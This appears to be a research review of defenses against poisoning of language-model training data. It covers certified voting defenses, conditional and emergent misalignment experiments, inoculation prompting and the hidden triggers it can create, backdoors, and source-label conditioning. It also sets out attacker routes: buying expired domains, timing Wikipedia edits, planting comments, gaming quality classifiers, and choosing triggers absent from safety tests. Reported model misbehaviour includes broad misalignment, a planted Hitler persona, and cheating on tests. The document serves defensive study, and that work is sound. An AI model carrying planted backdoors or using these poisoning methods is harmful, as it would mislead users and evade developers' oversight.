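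The attacker can regain some of the lost ground, for example by rehearsing on small models, which takes much less compute if the rehearsal covers only the last part of training. Rehearsal may also work better for descriptive poison than for altered images, because a pixel change exploits details of one particular network, whereas an article about how AI assistants behave means much the same to any model that can read it. This is a conjecture, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether a poison refined on a small model keeps its strength in a large one. Rehearsal could overestimate or underestimate that strength. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, so a poison might look weaker in a small model than it would be in a large one.

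Public data recipes also help an outside attacker, who can check drafts of poisoned documents against the published filters. Repeated releases weaken the reply further. A developer releases new models several times a year and collects fresh web text for many of them. An attacker can query each released model, see whether the poison had any effect, and publish a revised version in time for a later model. Earlier documents may stay online and enter the data again. The attacker still gets few tries and waits months between them, but each release gives feedback from a real target that the attacker didn't have to pay to train.

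Facial recognition also differs from language modelling in what counts as success. Someone who poisons their photographs to avoid being recognised fails as soon as one company trains a model that recognises their face, so a single good defense at any later date defeats the poison. Someone poisoning a language model may need to succeed with only one widely used model, for as long as people use it. A better training method discovered the following year would protect the next model but would not repair decisions people had already made with the previous one's help.

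A company training a face-recognition model can also tell whether the poison is working, because the model fails to recognise people. A language-model developer may have no comparable signal, because poison that teaches a narrow behaviour can leave scores on general tests unchanged. The developer may therefore never learn that it needs to change its method, even though it could do so later.

The reply is partly right. Success rates probably overstate what an outsider can do when they come from experiments that let the attacker revise without limit, or from attacks like those of Koh and colleagues, which rely on seeing the clean data. Some defenses that fail against an attacker with full knowledge may hold against one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested this for image defenses and described it as an open question at the time. The question is also open for poison-tolerant training.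 A developer can make the most of acting after the attacker by choosing some details once it has collected the data, such as the exact wording of the labels or the subjects of the good documents, and by not publishing them until the model is finished.

The defender's remaining advantage depends on who the attacker is. An outsider has to guess what will work and wait for the next release to find out, but an engineer on the training team might test the poison on the developer's intermediate models. That engineer is nearly as well placed as someone altering images to fool a finished classifier, so the presumption that an unattacked defense is weak applies almost as strongly.

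### Defenses that come with a proof

This argument does not apply to certified defenses, which have a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it holds even if the attacker designs the attack after the defense is fixed, and however much the attacker knows.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee of this kind for poisoned training data. The method divides the data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part by the example's own content, so adding or removing other examples cannot move it. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

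Suppose a developer divides its data among 250 models and, on some question, 180 vote for one answer and 70 for another. A document that an attacker adds or removes affects only one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches sides takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, reducing the lead of 110 by two. The number of changes needed to eliminate the lead is therefore

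(180 − 70) / 2 = 55.

With 54 changes, the leading answer still wins by at least 126 votes to 124. With 55, the vote could tie at 125 each, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would decide it. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes in those documents, even if the attacker knows in advance how the data is divided. Editing a document may move it to a different part, so each edit counts as one removal and one addition, and the guarantee covers only about half as many edits.

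The limit differs for each question because it depends on how lopsided the vote is. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was nine. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors if the trigger would do nothing without the poisoned data.

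This method is poorly suited to pretraining a large language model. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens, and dividing those among 250 models would leave each with 2 billion. Each model would be much less capable than one trained on all the data, and the developer would have to run all 250 to answer each question. The guarantee also shrinks on harder tasks, where a classifier trained on a small part of the data is wrong more often and the votes are closer. The difference between the results for handwritten digits and colour photographs suggests that it shrinks quickly.

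The guarantee also covers few documents compared with what an attacker might plant. Even if all 250 models agreed, it could not cover more than about 125 documents, and earlier researchers implanted a backdoor with only 250. A guarantee against 250 documents would take at least 500 models in complete agreement, with a billion tokens each. An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, but the proof no longer rules it out, so a developer who adopted the method for its proof would have little reason left to use it.

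Better mathematics may not change this by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* strengthens the guarantee by using each example in more than one classifier. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its central conjecture holds, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible when paired with the most data-efficient way of learning the task. In the voting scheme, for example, each model needs a certain amount of data to be useful, so the total amount of data limits how many useful models a developer can train, and the guarantee can never exceed half that number.

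Voting also requires answers that can match. Classifiers choose from a short list, but 250 language models asked to summarise a set of accounts would write 250 different summaries. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, but several words would often fit equally well, so the votes would often be close and a handful of documents could change the outcome. After one changed word, the rest of the text might also change, and the guarantee for the original wording would no longer apply.

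The argument that one document changes at most one vote would fail if a developer saved data by pretraining one shared model on everything and dividing only the fine-tuning data, and poison entered that shared model. Descriptive poison is in the text itself, so it could then influence all 250 voters at once. Levine and Feizi have a similar version, in which every classifier sees all the training inputs and only the labels are divided, but it protects against an attacker who changes labels.

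Differentially private training provides a guarantee in another way, by limiting how much a model can depend on any one example. It was originally meant to protect people's privacy, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it also gives some resistance to poisoning, because changing a few examples can have only a limited effect on the model. The limit loosens as the number of changed examples grows, so it offers less protection against an attacker who spreads the same description of AI behaviour over hundreds of articles.

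Voting could still protect smaller components of a training pipeline, such as the classifier that sorts documents by quality for conditioning. That classifier chooses from a few labels and needs relatively little data, so dividing its training examples among many models would be practical. The guarantee would cover poison in the classifier's own training data, but not an attacker's article that receives the trusted label because it is well written.

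## Bad behaviour that returns in particular contexts: a test of all three kinds of defense

A developer without a mathematical proof that a defense works has to rely on tests, and a test finds bad behaviour only in the situations it includes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, applied one of three remedies, and gave the models a standard safety test. They then repeated the test with prompts that resembled the harmful examples. The remedies were fine-tuning counterparts of dilution, post-training override and conditioning, and each left some bad behaviour that the standard test did not reveal.

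The harmful examples were of a kind that causes emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

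The standard test, from the same work, consists of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues usually sampled 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o score them for coherence and for agreement with human values. They excluded incoherent answers and counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 out of 100 on values as misaligned.

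In the original experiments, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt suggested a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues propose that harmful training both shifts how a model behaves in general and teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those of the training examples. A remedy may undo the general shift but leave the bad behaviour in those contexts. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the harmful training data.

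### Mixing in good examples

The team's equivalent of dilution was to mix harmful examples with harmless ones. In the first version, they generated recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When GPT-4o was trained on data with 20% poisoned recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

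The team then related each question to the sea. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. At this sample size, 1.4% is only a handful of answers. The bad behaviour was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

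Safe recipes outnumbered poisoned ones by four to one in the 20% mixture, but none of the safe ones contained fish, so the model had no safe examples to counter the poisoned fish recipes directly. Clean examples that lack the cue, in this case fish, may even help a model learn to rely on it.

The second version mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Here the cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Without the cue, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with the cue.

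| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Reducing the share of bad data from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only about a tenth, and GPT-4.1's by just over a quarter. Some misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code. On certain questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share, so over part of the range, models trained on more clean data behaved worse. The team trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

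The cue did not have to be exact. Telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though less than a code template did. The same pattern appeared in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad advice about computer security. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which an ordinary user could easily type without knowing its effect.

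### Training on good examples afterwards

To test the counterpart of post-training override, the team fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, it gave them 0.41% of the time, roughly ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. The team saw a similar gap with GPT-4.1, with a different source of chat data, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples.

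These results are fairly good for the defender. The later examples were general chat rather than programming tasks, but they still removed nearly all the misalignment that the coding prompt could bring out. They outnumbered the roughly 6,000 insecure code examples by less than two to one, yet left far less misalignment than a mixture with four good examples for every bad one. The team did not design the experiments for this comparison, but it suggests that the order of the data matters more than the proportions. Tice and colleagues also found that documents had more effect when they came late.

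A rate of 0.41% may still matter in a model that answers millions of coding questions, but it is a much smaller problem than a rate of 22%. The experiment also does not show how well a poison would work if an attacker designed it to survive later training, because the insecure code dataset was written for another purpose.

### Excusing the behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples with an added prompt that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to that prompt. The developer then runs the finished model without the prompt. Conditioning works in much the same way, although a document label in pretraining would describe a source or its quality rather than contain a request.

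Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When every training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English without that instruction, and still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half carried the instruction. The finished model answered in French. The second experiment is the closer parallel to conditioning, because the developer marks only part of the data.

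The proposed explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The same method, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method against a deliberate backdoor. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained an odd string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. An inoculation prompt describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor from working. The developer did not need to know the string or which examples contained it, but did have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker had used, because prompts that did not mention a trigger worked much less well. A prompt about unusual tokens might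 not help if the trigger were an ordinary subject, such as the accounts of a failing company, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it on four tasks. In one, they trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by passing the test case shown in the prompt and failing on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after the training than before it. Some of their other findings would help an attacker. The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it, and small changes of wording can matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's answer was correct reduced flattery far more than telling it to "respond as if" the answer was correct. Inoculation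 also made two of the six models tested more likely to comply with explicit requests for the bad behaviour.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code could still become broadly misaligned under the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt did not have to mention code. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then got misaligned answers from them by describing the assistant as direct and honest, or as "maximally truth-seeking". The same descriptions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

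A second experiment planted a persona in the training data through 90 examples in which the assistant gave personal details that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Few of these details would look suspicious on their own. The prompts in all 90 examples included a request for the same unusual answer format, which served as the trigger. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary. When the team requested that format and asked the trained models for their name, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

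The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, four of them never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Models trained without inoculation never gave the name under that prompt, so inoculation had created a new and stronger trigger.

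As expected, the inoculation prompt itself brings the behaviour back, since the method works by tying the two together. A developer could avoid using that prompt. The more serious problem is that other prompts also brought the behaviour back, including some with the opposite instruction, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The results varied widely between training runs. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. That prompt also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%, so it is weak evidence that inoculation created a trigger. Inoculation failed completely in one of the ten runs, and the team left that run out of the analysis. A different inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the name in every run, and the persona returned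 only under prompts very close to that one. The team treats the two sets of results as examples of what can happen rather than as a general pattern.

Excuses that varied from one example to the next had a weaker version of the same problem. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code for teaching or another legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on it were almost never misaligned on the ordinary questions. Their average rate of misalignment was 7.1% when the team added text that presented the questions as preparation for a class and said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

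In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) later found similar triggers in two Qwen models and tried to remove them by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the bad behaviour, attached it while the model learned from the mixed data, and then discarded it. They found no surprising triggers added by the basic version, either with prompts they wrote or with an automated search, but they regard this as weak evidence. The basic version also preserved less of the behaviour they wanted to keep, and a version that preserved more brought back some of the triggers. The developer still needs to know the bad behaviour well enough to train the adapter on it.

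*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow the trigger with a password. In tests with harmful advice, misalignment was highest when the correct password was used with the inoculation prompt, but some appeared even when the password was wrong or missing. So even if a developer keeps a trigger label secret to stop users from typing it, the bad behaviour could still appear without it.

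### When the model writes its own training data

In the experiments so far, a different model usually wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues also tested on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They asked models to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt, kept the confident wrong answers, and trained on them with the same prompt. The model could already produce these answers when asked, so training on them should have changed it less than training on another model's answers.

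The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated or closely resembled the excuse used in training. In the rows on teaching, the training prompts presented the request as material for a class or workshop.

| Model and training data | Answers from another model | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4 | 2.1 |
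| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The benefit depended on the model and the data. For GPT-4.1 on trivia, the exact inoculation prompt still worked as a trigger, but prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer did. Qwen3-32B barely benefited on the same task, but it did benefit when the team changed the filter so that the other model's answers were less like Qwen3-32B's own. In a further experiment, the team ranked wrong answers from most to least probable under the model. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% with those ranked fourth out of five, then fell to 7.4% with the least probable.

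Training on written reasoning also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but made no difference for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 6.3% after training on another model's final answers and 3.1% when the data also included the reasoning behind them. The team compares both figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that figure came from a different set of answers, so the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% better measures what the reasoning added.

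These reductions matter for production reinforcement learning, where models often learn from their own answers and reasoning, but they are less reassuring about planted documents. The model did not write the attacker's article and probably would not have written anything like it. A developer could have a model rewrite the article before training, which might make the wording more familiar, but most of the planted claims survived rewriting when Graf and colleagues tested it.

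### What an attacker could use

None of these experiments measured an adaptive attack. The team knew what was in the harmful data and chose test prompts to match, but nobody revised the data to get around a remedy. The cues were mostly accidental. For example, the insecure code was in Python, but its creators had not chosen Python to hide anything. The reported rates are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, nor are they an estimate of it, because a real attacker may control far less of the data.

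An attacker who knew the defense could choose a context that is common among the people the attacker wants to affect but rare in the developer's safety tests and later training. The developer would then have to find the bad behaviour without knowing which context triggers it, and testing every possible context is impractical. Searching was easier for the team because it could read the harmful examples first.

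All three remedies left bad behaviour in contexts that resembled the harmful data. This makes it less likely that an attacker would have to defeat dilution, conditioning and post-training override separately, since one well-chosen context might get past them all. However, the team did not test the remedies in combination, and the low rate of bad behaviour after later training suggests that a combination that includes later training could still leave much less of it than mixing alone.

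The evidence is less direct for descriptive poison, which only describes bad behaviour and enters earlier in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on small, artificial datasets that demonstrated the behaviour. Harmful examples also made up between about 3% and 90% of their mixed datasets, a far larger share than an outsider would control by placing a few hundred articles in a pretraining set. It is unknown whether so little description could create a similar hidden context, or whether that context would last through the much longer post-training that commercial assistants receive.

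## Conditioning: whether an attacker can obtain the trusted label

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer can describe the bad behaviour in advance. Conditioning requires the developer to know less, because they only have to label pretraining documents by source or quality. An attacker can defeat conditioning by getting the poison labelled as trusted, or by planting behaviour that appears even though the poison was labelled untrusted.

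### How developers train and run a labelled model

The developer first assigns a label c(x) to each document x. The label might be "good" or "bad", or the address of the website the document came from. In ordinary pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to maximise log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the document. With conditioning, the developer maximises

log p(x | c(x)) = Σ log p(xₜ | c(x), x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

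where xₜ is the document's t-th token and the sum covers all its tokens. In practice, the developer puts the label in front of the document, so that the model predicts every token with the label in view. After training, the developer puts the trusted label in front of each prompt, and the model continues the text as it would continue a trusted document.

This objective trains the model to use a label like any other text, to predict what comes next. It does not teach the model to distrust anything. The model can predict trusted documents well without a behaviour that appears only in documents with the untrusted label. But if poisoned documents carry the trusted label, the model learns to continue trusted text the way those documents do.

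Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the method on models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of code, and the team put a "good" marker before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. In separate experiments, the text was scored for toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and breaches of a Python style guide. The average toxicity of the model's text was 0.0011 under the good marker, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Deleting low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method the team tried. Using the markers from the beginning of training worked better than training on the scores only in the second half, with final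 scores for personal information of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively.

These results show that a model can learn from bad text without reproducing it by default, but not what happens when the labels are wrong. The scorer that assigned the labels also graded the finished models, so if it had labeled some toxic text as good, it would probably have made the same error in the test.

The experiment included an adversary that wrote prompts, but not one that wrote training documents to obtain the good marker. The adversary was another language model, which searched for prompts that drew bad text from the finished model and improved its search over ten rounds. The conditioned model did up to ten times better than an ordinary one on toxicity and personal information, but its scores were still getting worse after ten rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off.

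### Web addresses as labels

Scoring every sentence takes extra computing, whereas web crawls already record each page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. They put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, then used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without a domain name. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

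The address also affects the finished model's output. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address at the start of the prompt, the model produced less toxic text. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 61% with the address of a trivia website and 54% with that of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts.

Later experiments found more mixed gains in efficiency. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) could not reproduce MeCo's benefit with different data and tests. It did find that a model trained with full web addresses on 90% of documents throughout training needed only 60 billion tokens to match the score an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. This advantage appeared with five worked examples in the prompt but largely disappeared with none. Coarse quality scores and topic labels brought no clear gain. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues,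 2025), found that quality scores in tenths of a point sped up training about as much as addresses did, but that using both together added nothing.

This matters for security because developers are more likely to adopt labels that also make training cheaper, which on this evidence are addresses and finely graded quality scores. None of these teams planted text to test whether it would receive a favourable label.

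### What a model learns from text it has reason to trust

A trusted label may affect how much a model learns from a document during training, as well as which style of behaviour it selects when it runs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on data that was seven-eighths junk, which greatly reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. Marking the useful documents with a special token partly reversed this reduction. They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before Wikipedia's paragraphs, and conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. In their experiment, the marked documents were all useful. If a planted document carried the token, the model might learn its content more thoroughly than if the developer had used no labels.

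Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about 4,000 famous people, many of whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Other training examples stated which person each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two tags, also random strings. Statements with the "reliable" tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the "unreliable" tag contradicted them. They then trained the model on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions or answers. The model absorbed more of the new statements that carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for telling the tags apart.

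In a variation, 5% of the statements under the reliable tag were false and 5% of those under the unreliable tag were true. The model absorbed the false statements under the reliable tag more than the true ones under the unreliable tag, even though other training examples contradicted those false statements.

This result favours an attacker who can obtain a trusted label, but the experiment differed considerably from descriptive poisoning. The false statements concerned only which person an alias stood for, the team tested whether the model could name that person rather than how it behaved, and the data was artificial. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on descriptive poison under the trusted label and measured its behaviour, so it remains unknown how much the label would strengthen such a poison.

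Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that the effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. In one test, the model did better on statements with a source tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and the team could not explain why. In a similar experiment with a single round of training, the model did better on statements with the reliable tag.

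In these experiments, models learned to trust a tag when the text carrying it agreed with the rest of the data. The team warns that widespread errors, such as conspiracy theories, could likewise agree with one another and lead a model to trust them. An attacker might also build a site's reputation by publishing accurate articles for years before adding the poison.

### When the address is right and the author is not

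A crawler records the address of each page it fetches, so an attacker cannot simply invent one. But an address identifies a website, not the person who wrote the text on it, and the website's owner may also change.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could gain control of part of a training dataset. Many image datasets at the time were lists of captions and web addresses, from which users had to download the images themselves. Some of the domains had since expired and were for sale. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

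They described a different weakness in Wikipedia, where volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Many developers train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, for which articles were copied in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore have changed an article just before it was copied, and the change would have stayed in the snapshot after volunteers removed it from the site. The team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and reported the problems to the people responsible. Six of the ten image datasets adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original.

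Carlini and colleagues studied whether poison could enter the data at all and did not examine labels. If the dataset had been labelled by web address, however, the attacker's image would have been attributed to the domain's former owner, and the vandalised article to Wikipedia. A developer could use the fingerprint check to catch a domain that changed hands after the dataset was compiled, but not to determine whether the original author deserved trust.

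Comment sections on ordinary websites let strangers add text under somebody else's web address. Graf and colleagues, who made the earlier estimate of a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They copied the pages that had comments, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words, and ran the copies through the filters of an open model's data pipeline. About 29% of the pages passed simple rules, 40% of those passed the checks for English, and 47% of those passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments.

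The planted text made little difference because the quality filter scores a whole page, and most of the page was the host's own writing. In one case the team inserted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed with a score nearly 300 times the minimum.

If a developer used the same score to assign labels, the comment would get the label of the host's article and carry the host's address. Requiring both a reputable address and a high score would therefore be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since a comment on a good article on a reputable site would have both. Graf and colleagues measured whether planted text reached the data, but not what label it would have received.

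The 0.13% figure may be too high for some attackers, because it assumes an attacker could post on every page with comments. In another count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages survived filtering as often as other pages with comments, the figure would fall to about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted claims that one company was better than a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest base model, the rate was 52.5% with clean data and 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000 of 52 billion. After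 further training on example conversations, the difference from a clean model shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. When the planted claims had no question-and-answer markers, the largest model showed no effect after that training, even with a hundred times as much planted text. These models had no source labels, so the experiment does not show how conditioning would have changed the result. It does suggest that conditioning would have to counter the effect of very small amounts of planted text in the base model, and that ordinary post-training may remove some of the effect that remains.

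A developer can reduce the problem by labelling passages instead of pages. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or flagging pages that let anyone post. Finer labels might be worthwhile even without an attacker, because Korbak and colleagues found that a marker before each sentence or line worked substantially better than one before the whole document.

Small websites are also a problem, because a few dozen planted comments could affect a large share of a site's pages and so change what the model associates with its address. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, the most common 2% of addresses supplied 65% of the text and each covered more than about 100 documents, while most of the others covered fewer. This weakness would matter little if the developer ran the model under Wikipedia's label, but it could matter if the developer used the label of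 a specialist journal that it trusts on the accounts of failing companies.

### When the page misstates its own source

Some information about a document, such as the author's name, the publisher and the date, comes from the document itself, and an attacker can put anything in those fields. A developer would do better to build labels only from what its own crawler observed.

An accurate label does not remove false attributions from the text it labels. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which phrases like "according to Wikipedia" in a prompt improved a model's answers, so models evidently respond to sources named in ordinary prose. A planted article that credits its claims about AI assistants to a respected newspaper might therefore influence the model more, even if the developer has correctly labelled the article as coming from an unknown site. This is a conjecture, and the effect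 could be small.

A similar problem arises if the label is readable text. A document could contain a line in the same format as the label, naming a more reputable source, or a new site could have a name that sounds reputable. Gao and colleagues found that an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", improved the model's answers to common-knowledge questions. The model had apparently learned something about what a trustworthy address looks like, as well as about particular addresses.

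Replacing each address with a random code would deal with both problems. An outsider cannot copy a code that the developer has kept secret, and an attacker gains nothing from a reputable-sounding name once the developer has replaced it with a code. Gao and colleagues found that the average test score was 56.7% with both readable addresses and meaningless strings. Codes would not help with comments on a trusted site, because those comments would receive the site's code.

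### When the classifier prefers the attacker's style

A quality classifier can give fluent text a high score even if the text is false. *Beyond URLs*, for example, took its scores from a simple statistical model trained on 410,000 web pages that the language model Llama 3 had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value.

An attacker who writes a whole article has more influence over the score than one who adds a comment to someone else's page, and can test revisions against any public classifier. The defense then depends on how the classifier performs on text written to score well, which its accuracy on ordinary web pages may not predict.

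The one relevant test was mildly encouraging for defenders. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using earlier results to improve the comments' chances of passing the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. However, rewriting a short comment can do little to change the score of a long page, and the attack aimed only to reach a minimum score, not to earn the highest grade. The result might be quite different for complete articles.

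An attacker who imitates curated text could obtain many more trusted labels. If 1,000 planted documents reach the training data and the labeller gives 2% of them the trusted label, the attacker has 20 trusted documents. If imitating curated text raises that rate to 40%, the attacker has 400. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

The same reasoning gives the cost of each trusted document. If an attempt reaches the data with probability p, and the labeller then trusts it with probability q, the attacker needs on average

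1 / (p × q)

attempts for each trusted document. Taking 0.13% for p purely as an illustration, the attacker would need about 38,000 attempts when q is 2%, and about 1,900 when q is 40%. A developer who had tested the labeller only on ordinary low-quality text might see the lower rate and plan for an attack twenty times more expensive than the real one.

A stricter threshold would lower both rates but put more honest text under the untrusted label. This does less harm with conditioning than with filtering, because the model still learns from the honest text. How many trusted documents an attacker needs to change the model's behaviour is a separate question.

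### When the untrusted label does not contain the behaviour

Even if the labeller makes no mistakes and every poisoned document carries the untrusted label, the model still trains on all of those documents. In the experiment with aliases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model did slightly worse on new questions about people for whom it had seen a false statement under the unreliable tag than about people for whom it had seen no statement. They conclude that the model had absorbed some of the false statements, even though nothing in the training questions rewarded it for doing so.

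The risk is greater if the developer runs the model without a label. In that case the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of document it is continuing. In an idealised model that handles this consistently, the probability of an answer y is an average over the possible labels:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) × p(y | prompt, c),

where the sum runs over the labels c. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a model misbehaves half the time under the untrusted label and never under the trusted one. If the prompt suggests a 10% chance that the text comes from an untrusted source, the model will misbehave 5% of the time. If the prompt closely resembles the poisoned articles and the chance rises to 60%, it will misbehave 30% of the time. An attacker would therefore want to write about a subject that trusted sources rarely cover, so that the subject alone makes the untrusted label more likely.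 The fine-tuned models of Dubiński and colleagues behaved in much this way when a prompt resembled their harmful training examples.

How well a model can infer the missing label seems to depend on the length of the prompt. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, where they knew which set of grammatical rules had produced each text. For some models, they put labels identifying the rules before half the training texts. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table gives the percentage of grammatical continuations.

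| Length of prompt in tokens | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 0 |
| 10 | 83 | 74 |
| 25 | 82 | 83 |
| 50 | 83 | 82 |

The models trained with full labels could not identify which rules applied from only five tokens, but with 50 or 100 tokens they could do so about as well as models trained without labels. If natural language works similarly, a one-line question may give the model little information about which source to imitate, while a long set of company accounts pasted into the prompt may give it much more. A developer who checked for leaks only with short questions could miss behaviour that appears with long documents. Real websites differ in less clear-cut ways than artificial grammars, so these exact lengths may not apply to them.

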